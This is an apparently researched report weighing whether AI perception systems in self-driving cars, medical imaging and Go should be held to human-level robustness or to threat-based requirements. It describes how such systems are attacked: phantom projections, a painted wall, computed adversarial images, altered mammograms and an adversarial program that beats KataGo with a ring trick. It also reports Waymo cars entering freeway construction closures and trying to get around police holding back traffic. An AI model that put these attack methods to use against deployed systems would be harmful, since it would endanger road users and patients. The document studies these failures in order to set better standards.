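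Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2022) tested NIEON, a model of an ideal driver, in computer reconstructions of fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, in which it had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's software prevented 75%. Out of every 100 such crashes, about 38 would still happen with NIEON and 25 with the software. The software therefore reduces crashes by about a third compared with NIEON, and by three-quarters compared with the real drivers. Waymo ran this comparison itself, on a small set of crashes, but it is a much harder test than a comparison with average drivers. No real person could match NIEON for long, because everyone has to check mirrors and look at signs.

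An idealised driver also gives a more stable standard, because it stays fixed until someone revises it. The average driver gets safer when police catch more drunk drivers and more dangerous when phones become more distracting, so a standard based on the average changes for reasons unrelated to the machine. But someone has to choose the numbers for an idealised driver, and Olleja and colleagues point out that Regulation 157 gives no sources for the values in its first model.

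### The wider UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved rules for fully automated driving, with no driver waiting to take over. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the legal process is slower. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, presents the text as draft Regulation No. 185. As of early December 2026 the regulation is not yet in force. It will become binding at the end of January 2027, six months after the notice, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

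The new regulation relies less on a fixed model driver. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe rules based mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale, with less weight on pass-or-fail tests. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance on the careful driver, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, either by simulating a reference driver or by describing careful behaviour, and would allow for national differences.

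This avoids writing one flawed set of driver response times into law for every situation. But it also gives manufacturers more room to choose a reference driver who is easy to match. A company could pick one who reacts slowly, as Regulation 157's first model does in quick cut-ins, and approval would then depend on whether the authority noticed.

### Projected people and painted walls

All of these models assume that the driver takes time to respond but never misperceives what is there. In Regulation 157's first model, the response time starts when a car strays 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and the model doesn't include the possibility that the driver mistakes a shadow for a car. The models therefore can't be used to determine what a careful driver would do when someone deliberately tries to fool the driver's vision.

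The wider text of Regulation 157 does cover such cases. It defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from, among other things, "false/missed detection", whatever caused the error. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a vehicle that a person drives competently and carefully. To apply this definition to a deception, an authority needs to know whether the same deception would fool a careful driver.

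Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, projected a human figure onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X. The car's driver-assistance system treated the figure as a real pedestrian and slowed down. They also inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement on a roadside screen, and the car reacted even though the sign appeared for less than half a second. A human driver would probably recognise the projection as a flat patch of light as they got closer, though at night they might reasonably slow down first. Many drivers would miss the stop sign, and one who noticed it would know that a sign in an advertisement doesn't apply to traffic. The researchers' proposed defence checks an object's brightness, surface, depth and surroundings, which are similar to the cues people use.

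The painted wall is a more dangerous deception because a driver who is fooled keeps going. In March 2025 the engineer and video maker Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y, with its Autopilot system on, towards a foam wall painted with a picture of the road behind it. The car drove through the wall, while a second car fitted with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, stopped. This was a staged demonstration with few trials, and Rober did not use Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, so it is weak evidence about how often such systems fail. Nobody tested whether human drivers would have stopped. A good picture seen from far away and straight ahead might fool a person briefly. But as the car approaches, everything in a flat picture appears to grow at the same rate, while on a real road near objects appear to grow faster than distant ones. The edges of the wall would also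 stop matching the scenery, so an attentive driver at moderate speed would very probably brake in time.

In 2010, road-safety campaigners in West Vancouver, Canada, set out to fool drivers in a similar way by sticking a stretched picture of a girl chasing a ball onto the road near a school. She seemed to stand upright from about 30 metres away, then flattened out as drivers got closer. The picture could well fool drivers for a moment, but slowing down was the right response, because a driver who isn't sure whether a child is in the road should assume that one is. A self-driving car that slowed down for the same picture would not have been careless. Braking so hard that the car behind ran into it would be careless, but the fault would lie in the braking as much as in the perception.

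Other road markings aim at a driver's sense of speed. Before some British roundabouts, yellow bars cross the road at shorter and shorter intervals, so a driver who keeps a steady speed passes them increasingly often and may feel that the car is accelerating. The bars fool people at least to some degree, but simulator experiments by Godley, Triggs and Fildes (2000) suggest that evenly spaced lines slow drivers about as well, which would make the bars mainly a warning. A car that measures speed from its wheels does not have this illusion and can slow down for the roundabout without it.

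| Deception | Effect on the machine | Would a careful person be fooled? |
|---|---|---|
| Figure projected on the road | Slowed for it | Perhaps briefly, at night |
| Stop sign flashed on a screen | Reacted to it | Very unlikely |
| Wall painted as a road | Drove through it | Perhaps from far away, probably not up close |
| Picture of a child on the road | No test here | Yes, for a moment |
| Bars at shrinking intervals | None on measured speed | Yes, to some degree |

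The answers in the last column are mostly informed guesses, and an authority would need experiments to rule on them. The picture tests of Hu and colleagues measure what people recognise but not how they brake, while the driver models cover braking and assume recognition. A careful-driver standard for deception needs data on both, preferably from people in a moving car or a good simulator.

### A low crash rate and a closed road

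Waymo's safety record is much better than the human average. Company figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The independent insurance-institute study by Teoh and colleagues also found a lower crash rate, which TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The advantage varies widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts it at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco.

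These comparisons are with actual drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. They are therefore better evidence that self-driving cars meet the UK's aim of safer roads than that they meet its aim of matching careful drivers. The comparisons also cover the whole service, including remote staff who can help a car in difficulty. Waymo keeps changing its software, and Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that this makes firm conclusions difficult.

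On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. There were no collisions or injuries. Six days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures, which evidently didn't fix the problem.

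A careful driver very rarely does either of these things. The best argument for tolerating them anyway is that, if the 82% figure holds, human drivers have between five and six times as many injury crashes per mile, so sending passengers back to ordinary cars could injure more people than the strange mistakes would. People also make mistakes that Waymo's cars don't, such as falling asleep, and it seems arbitrary to forgive only the familiar kind.

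That argument works only where the crash record applies. Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in California in November 2025 and paused them for part of 2026, so freeways probably account for a small share of the 270 million miles. A car that enters a closure without hitting anyone also adds nothing to the crash count, however close it came to a road worker. Three entries without an injury are very little evidence of safety, because even if each entry had an independent 63% chance of causing an injury, all three would be harmless 5% of the time. The true risk is probably far lower, but three entries can't establish that. The cars also share software, so they may all make the same mistake.

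Good average safety is not enough under the laws either. Regulation 157 defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level of risk", which would allow gains in one place to offset losses in another. But it separately requires the system to obey traffic rules and respond to enforcement vehicles, and it lists road construction among the events that may require a person to take over. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to do that. The UK Act likewise has separate tests for whether a vehicle can travel safely and whether it can travel legally.

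A low harm rate is a good reason to let self-driving cars keep operating where they achieved it, but it doesn't excuse a known failure that keeps recurring. California's response to Waymo is consistent with this. The company still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but it is banned from freeways until it shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Driving more safe miles elsewhere would not meet that condition.

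## The case for requiring more than human robustness

California banned Waymo's cars from freeways over mistakes that nobody had provoked. An attacker trying to provoke one would have advantages against a car's software that nobody has against a human driver. They could buy the same camera unit, or download the network if it is public, and privately test it on as many pictures as they liked, because it wouldn't get tired or suspicious as a person would. With full access to the network, they could also compute a change to a picture that would fool it, instead of finding one by trial and error. Whatever fools the copy should also fool every other unit with the same software.

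This is the main argument for requiring more robustness from machines than from people. Another is that some machines are used to catch what people miss, and a machine that misses the same things cannot do that.

### One scene and 100,000 cars

Suppose that 100,000 drivers each misread 1% of scenes, and that their mistakes are independent. Another 100,000 cars all run a single model that also misreads 1% of scenes. If every driver and every car is shown the same scene, about 1,000 drivers will misread it, while the cars will either all misread it or all read it correctly.

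| How the scene was chosen | Errors among drivers | Errors among cars |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected number) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| By an attacker | about 1,000 | 100,000 |

For a random scene, the expected number of errors is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 in both fleets. The number of drivers who misread the scene is nearly always between 900 and 1,100, whereas the cars all misread it 1 time in 100 and otherwise all read it correctly. An attacker with a copy of the model would need about 100 random tries to find a scene that fools every car. Even if the attacker could somehow test a million scenes on all the drivers, the worst would fool only about 1,150 of them.

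Raising the model's average accuracy doesn't help much. If the model misread only one scene in 10,000, a random search would find such a scene in about 10,000 tries, which a computer can easily run, and that scene would fool all 100,000 cars.

The figure of 100,000 is an upper limit, though. A sticker on a stop sign affects only the cars that pass it, and their cameras capture it from different angles and in different light, so some cars would probably classify it correctly. To reach the whole fleet, an attacker would need stickers in many places or an image displayed to many cars, such as an advertisement on roadside screens across the country.

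Identical cars can also fail together without an attacker. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped working at about the same time in Wuhan, according to traffic police (cited in Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). Some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes. The fault may not have involved perception, but 100 human drivers would be very unlikely to stop at once for no visible reason.

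### Shared illusions, mixed fleets and updates

Real drivers' mistakes are not fully independent, since a sign behind a branch is hard for everyone to read. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, makes a similar point about AI models. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, and many models get the hardest questions wrong. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 contains an illusion that fools 90% of drivers, and that drivers misread 0.91% of all other scenes. Their average error is still

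0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 0.91% ≈ 1%,

but an attacker who knows the illusion can fool 90,000 of them. The human fleet is then nearly as exposed as the cars. Its remaining advantage is that such an illusion is harder to find, because nobody can run a copy of a driver.

Another reply is to make the cars less alike. Suppose ten different models each run 10,000 cars. An attack that works on only one model causes 10,000 errors, and the other cars make about 900 ordinary errors. If the attack also fools half of the other cars, it causes 55,000 errors. The benefit of using different models depends on how often an attack on one also works on the others.

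Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out when separately trained models avoid failing together by chance. If a model trained on a random dataset has probability q of getting a particular case wrong, then t models, each trained on its own random dataset, all get it wrong with probability qᵗ. With q at 10%, three models all fail only once in 1,000 times. But companies often have just one dataset. Retraining on the same data helps if the errors come from random choices made during training, but not if the data lack the relevant examples. If one picture in 10,000 shows a rare type of sign, a random dataset of 10,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none, and every model trained on it may then miss that sign. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 46,000 pictures. These results cover only chance failures, and an attacker who has studied the finished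 models is a harder problem.

Models from different companies may also be more alike than they look. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, cites earlier experiments in which attacks computed on one model also fooled others with a similar structure, in some cases every time. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found the same pattern among language models trading in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Neither result is about road signs, but both are reasons to measure whether the models in a mixed fleet fail together before relying on the mix.

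Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried about everyone using one algorithm. Their main example is hiring, where they accept that gaming can be more rewarding when there is only one algorithm to target. But an employer can average the scores of several algorithms, so a trick that works on only one of them gains less. A car could similarly carry several networks and slow down when they disagree. That would need more computing power in every car, and it would fail against a picture that fools most of the networks.

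Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a single algorithm may make bias easier to detect and remove. The same is true of safety faults, since one update can repair every copy, whereas someone has to teach drivers one at a time. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 cases of its cars driving into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). One repair could reach all of those robotaxis, but Waymo's cars drove into another closure in November. An update also comes too late to prevent the first attack, which an attacker can time to do the most damage.

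### Superhuman Go programs and a trick that amateurs can stop

The board game Go shows how well such repairs hold up against a persistent attacker. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. The best programs are far stronger than any person. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took a two-stone head start against KataGo, a leading open-source program. Shin lost the first game (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026) and won the other two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

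Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network about any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Its training used about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

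The attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the program then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

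The trick apparently still works. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the top programs by "playing dumb", even when the program is nine stones ahead. This is one player's claim, but it fits the results of attempts to fix the problem.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, after which the original attack almost stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against attackers trained specifically to beat it. The first was KataGo's own repair, after more than a year of training on ring positions. The second was a program trained over nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. The third was a program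 built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board to each other more directly.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

In all three cases the defender searched 65,536 positions per move, more than enough to play at a top human level. The attackers all used variations on the same ring trick. Amateurs can stop them almost every time, for example by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring first.

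A later design did better on a more limited test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed transformer layers with the usual kind. In positions from 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. An attacker trained against the new network would probably succeed more often, as happened with every defence Tseng and colleagues tried.

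The Go results show that a mixed fleet can stop an attacker who merely reuses an old attack, but its models can still share the same underlying weakness. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But people who understood the attack adapted it and beat both programs, along with several others.

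Go also avoids a problem with pictures, where people have to supply the right answer, because the rules of the game determine who won. For a safety standard, the results show only that superhuman average play doesn't guarantee ordinary competence under attack. They don't show that human competence would be too low a standard, since an amateur's would have been enough to stop these attacks.

Tseng and colleagues propose calling a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The person doesn't have to know when to step in, because an all-knowing observer picks the moment. This standard is much stricter than matching people's average score, and none of the Go programs they tested meets it. But a machine can meet it and still fail where people also fail.

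### Altered scans and artificial faces

Medical images can fool both people and AI models. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained and tested a breast cancer detection network on 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. They then altered the mammograms to add or remove signs of cancer, using generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

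The diagnostic network correctly classified 363 of the original test images but changed its answer on the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer changed its answer in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them did so in 209 of 319. The network also distinguished forged cancer images from forged healthy ones better than it distinguished real ones. It gave a random cancer image a higher score than a random healthy one 82% of the time for real images and 94% of the time for altered ones, with each altered image labelled by what the forgery was meant to show.

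Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, fake or unsure. Each radiologist spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They next viewed 100 real images beside their altered versions, with the differences displayed, and were tested again on new images. Two radiologists improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%.

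We can't conclude from these numbers that the radiologists did better or worse than the network, because the network looked for cancer and the radiologists looked for forgery. Nobody asked the radiologists for a diagnosis, although one who believed a forged image would probably have made the wrong one. The network's mistake is also odd, because "no cancer" is a fair description of an image from which the forger has removed every sign of a tumour, even though it is dangerously wrong about the patient. In such cases, as the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) points out, the problem is whether the evidence itself is authentic.

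Newer studies suggest that doctors are generally poor at spotting fake scans, and that their performance depends heavily on whether they expect any. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* (2026) reports that Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 experienced radiologists on artificial chest X-rays, first without warning them and then after telling them that some were fake. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), two neuroradiologists judged scans of pituitary tumours. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025) compared fakes made with GANs, an older method, and diffusion, a newer one that builds a picture by gradually removing noise.

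| Fake images | Viewers | Fakes spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, no warning | 17 radiologists | 41% |
| Chest X-rays, after a warning | 17 radiologists | 75% |
| Pituitary scans | 2 neuroradiologists | 19% |
| Colon polyps, GAN | 32 gastroenterologists | 100% |
| Colon polyps, diffusion | 32 gastroenterologists | 23% |

The neuroradiologists also called 17% of the real scans fake, so they could hardly tell real scans from fake ones. The polyp study used only four fakes of each kind, but the gap between them is very large, and senior doctors did no better than trainees. A requirement to match doctors at this task would weaken every time forgers got a better tool.

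The results for faces are similar. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 people with exceptional face-recognition skills were better at spotting artificial faces than 381 ordinary viewers, so "human-level" depends on which humans are tested. Familiarity with a face may not help much. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) reports this result for pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT. The researchers made sure the faces were large enough to inspect and did not allow mobile phones, so many people would probably do worse in everyday life.

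A bank that checks identity photographs needs a detector that performs much better than people do, but it may not be able to get one. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026) concludes that current automatic tools are not accurate enough either. A hospital might protect its scans better by controlling who can edit the files than by relying on people or machines to notice forgeries.

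### Where people are too low a bar, and the price of a higher one

Detecting fakes is the clearest case where human performance is too low a standard, because a machine could match people and still be nearly useless. A similar problem arises when a machine serves as a radiologist's second reader. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) tested a network against 14 human readers on 720 exams, with the aim of helping them find cancers. Suppose a radiologist and a machine each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are independent, only 1% of cancers go undetected, but if they miss the same ones, the machine adds nothing. The radiologist scores zero on the cancers they miss, so a useful machine has to do better on those, even if its overall accuracy is no higher.

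Whether human-level robustness is too low a standard for identical machines depends on how many of them an attacker can reach. A model in one factory, behind a locked door, is not very different from one worker with the same error rate. But for a model in 100,000 cars, matching a person's average score provides very little protection if an attacker can get a copy of the model and show the same picture to many of the cars.

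Requiring more than human robustness can take more computation and weaken ordinary performance, as it did in Go. The network that went through nine rounds of attack and defence took about 30% more computation in total than the one it started from. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. The new network then lost 66% of ordinary games to the original. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since Ju and colleagues' mixed network both played better and resisted the old attack better. But vision networks also usually lose some accuracy on clean pictures when they are made more robust, and a sign reader that makes more mistakes on ordinary days is worse for everyone on the road.

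A company that pays for more robustness may still not get it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of robustness guarantees, argues that defences tend to address particular attacks, while an attacker needs only one undefended route. Some robustness targets may also be impossible to meet, because a strong enough attack changes a picture so much that people no longer see its original class.

Delay also does harm if the machines are already safer than people in normal use, as Waymo's cars seem to be. If human drivers in a city cause 1,000 injury crashes a year and driverless cars would cause 200, holding the cars back for a year to make them harder to attack would result in 800 more crashes. The delay is justified only if the attacks it prevents would have caused more than that on average, as they would if there were more than an 8% chance that year of an attack causing 10,000 crashes. For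 a few hundred cars in one district, the risk is probably much smaller. It grows as more cars run the same software, so a regulator could reasonably let a small fleet operate with human-level robustness and require more before the fleet expands.

That regulator would still have to decide how much more robustness to require. No one has measured how people do against the worst possible attack, so no one can test whether a system is "twice as robust as a driver."

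## The case for setting requirements by threat instead of by human ability

A regulator can avoid that problem by setting the requirement without reference to how well people drive. An engineer then asks who might attack the system, what they could do to it and how much harm would follow, and uses the answers to work out how often the system may fail.

If someone has knocked a stop sign flat, a careful driver who doesn't know the junction may drive straight through. A car whose camera also misses the sign has matched human performance, but the crossing traffic is in danger either way. A requirement based on the hazard would limit the chance of a collision, and the manufacturer might meet it with a map of stop signs, without improving the camera.

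### Real attackers and small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the knocked-over sign to criticise most of the research on defences at the time. Well over fifty papers assumed that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a small norm bound. Many of them justified these rules on security grounds, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable and found none. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it over. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle, while a subtle computed pattern takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual network.

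They sort attackers by what the altered input still has to do.

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to see any change | None found |
| A given picture or video must keep its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must look ordinary | Disguising a face from a camera while guards watch |
| The input must carry a message or do a job | Spam and malicious software |
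| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate cropping or a large border, so a copyright filter has to handle changes far larger than any small perturbation budget allows. Security guards constrain attackers differently, because they can stop someone whose disguise looks odd. In both cases, human perception limits what the attacker can do, and the requirement can be set without knowing whether people would outperform the machine.

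Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-known robust network that classifies handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within its L-infinity budget. But the network had no resistance when the team altered only the background of each picture, by as much as they liked. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle and required no knowledge of the network, typically found an error within about six tries.

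An attacker may not need to alter any pictures, since they can keep submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier by raising the error rate on ordinary pictures.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, partly disagrees with this last argument. Goodfellow thinks that security also depends on whether an error is easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many networks, as errors from small computed changes are. How much ordinary accuracy to give up for protection should then depend on how often attackers are present. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one network with extra protection was a better choice than an unprotected one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

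Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that nobody can check every picture sent to a system that verifies millions of faces, so an attacker has little reason to hide the change. This criticism applies to norm budgets and also to any requirement that covers only the changes people can tolerate. Such a requirement omits the bag over the sign, because a person can't read the sign through it either.

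### From a tolerable failure rate to a permitted miss rate

Aviation engineers routinely set requirements by starting from the harm a failure could cause. Pai (2025) does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A camera takes a series of pictures, a neural network checks each one for the sign, and a simple rule determines whether to raise the alarm.

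Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a failed warning counts as a minor failure, and aviation guidance allows one per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide that allowance among the system's parts with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole. The share for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two such signs, which leaves one missed sign in 5,000 (2 × 10⁻⁴).

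The next step is to calculate how many chances the network has to detect the sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, and the system examines 12 pictures in that time.

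The alarm sounds if the network finds the sign in at least six of the 12, so the system fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses each picture with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(no warning) = sum over i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. With p = 0.1, nearly all of the risk comes from exactly seven misses:

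792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

The other terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000. The permitted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that misses one picture in ten can therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. Pai calculates that a test needs about 26,400 independent pictures to measure the miss rate precisely enough.

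The pilot's three-second response time is a human figure, but it isn't a standard the camera has to meet. It still affects how accurate the network must be. If pilots took four seconds, only about three metres would remain, enough for two pictures at the same rate, and the network would have to be far more accurate.

The weak point is the assumption of independence, since 12 pictures of one sign in just over a second look much alike. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it every time, and the network misses 9.9% of pictures of all other signs. Its average miss rate is

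0.001 + 0.999 × 0.099 ≈ 0.0999,

which meets the limit of 0.1. Yet at least one sign in 1,000 now produces no warning, five times the tolerable rate. Pai accepts that the pictures aren't independent and says that the final tests must use realistic sequences. Those tests are essential, because the limit on single pictures would not reveal the dirty sign.

### Adding an attacker to the sum

Pai assumes that nobody has tampered with the pictures and leaves robustness to later work, suggesting that engineers could divide the permitted error rate between ordinary mistakes and failures of robustness. How to divide it depends on how common attacks are. Let a be the share of signs that an attacker has altered and s the chance that an alteration prevents the warning. With ordinary failures at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the system meets its target if

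a × s + (1 − a) × 5 × 10⁻⁵ ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴,

or roughly s ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ / a.

| Signs that attackers have altered | Share of attacks that may succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | All of them |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% |

This is a definite robustness requirement without a human benchmark. But nobody knows a, and it isn't fixed, since attackers have more reason to try if the system is easy to fool. The average can also hide a targeted attack. If someone altered every no-entry sign at one small airport, the rate across all flights would barely change, but aircraft at that airport would have no protection.

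An attack can also undermine the first step of the derivation. A failed warning counts as minor because the pilot is watching too. A bag over the sign hides it from both the pilot and the camera, so the failure may be much worse than minor. Because people are often the backup, even an engineer with no interest in human-level performance needs to know which attacks fool them.

### Listing the conditions in advance

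A permitted miss rate means little without the conditions in which it applies. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma et al., 2025) proposes writing every robustness requirement as a performance demand plus a bounded set of conditions. In the paper's example, the detector in a car 50 metres from a crossing must find the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The requirement then specifies the camera conditions in which the detector must do this, starting with a camera in perfect order.

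To find the conditions, Shahbeigi and colleagues begin with a published list of 30 things that degrade a car camera's pictures, such as a misaligned lens, a scratch or an unstable power supply. Experts pick out the relevant ones, give each a few grades of severity and rule out impossible combinations. This leaves five groups of causes, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. If any combination from one group could occur with any from the others, there would be more than 80 million combinations in total. The researchers leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work.

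In the table, a lens scratch has three grades, but "malicious attacks" has only two, absent or present. That is too coarse for a security requirement, which would need a full threat model. "Present" could mean a teenager with a laser pointer or a laboratory with a copy of the network, and no system could meet a requirement that covered every possible attacker.

A list also leaves out whatever its writers did not think of. This one omits reflections that produce ghost images, for example. A rule based on human vision has an advantage here, because a person can usually say whether the pedestrian is still visible under a distortion that no engineer anticipated.

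Lists of threats also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on or study perception for cars. The interviewees described accuracy thresholds that lag behind new networks and sensors, and risk scores that change with the method of analysis. Threats probably change even faster, because once an attack is published, people without the expertise to devise it can download and use it. Human eyesight will be much the same in ten years, but a company that sets requirements by threat has to keep revising them.

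### A guarantee that mentions no human

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter a network's answer, whatever method the attacker uses, so there is no need to list attacks one by one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get this guarantee for large networks. The method adds random noise to each of many copies of a picture, runs the network on them all and takes the most common label.

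Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ for each pixel value, and the winning label has probability p, which is above one half. The label then can't change as long as the attacker's change d satisfies

‖d‖₂ < R, where R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula works because the noisy copies of the original picture and those of the attacked picture overlap heavily when d is small compared with σ. An attacker can therefore lower the winning label's probability only so far, at worst to

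Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖₂ / σ).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guarantee extends to R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. After an attack of size 1, the classifier still gives the same label to at least 63% of noisy copies. In practice, a tester must estimate p from a sample. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and had 99.9% confidence in each guarantee.

On ImageNet, their method classified 49% of pictures correctly with a guarantee against any change up to an L2 size of 0.5, using a network that got 67% of unaltered pictures right. With a guarantee up to size 3, it classified 12% correctly, using a network that got 44% of unaltered pictures right.

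The formula doesn't depend on human ability, but it leaves out much else. A guarantee up to an L2 size of 0.5 doesn't cover even one pixel changed from black to white, let alone a sticker. The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct, so a smoothed network that mislabels a stop sign as a speed limit sign may be certified to keep making that error. The formula also doesn't determine how large R should be. A threat analysis could set R if real attackers kept their changes within an L2 limit, but Gilmer and colleagues' evidence suggests that hardly any do.

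### What the EU and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. Backup and fail-safe plans count towards robustness, so a provider may compensate for a weak camera by making the system around it safer.

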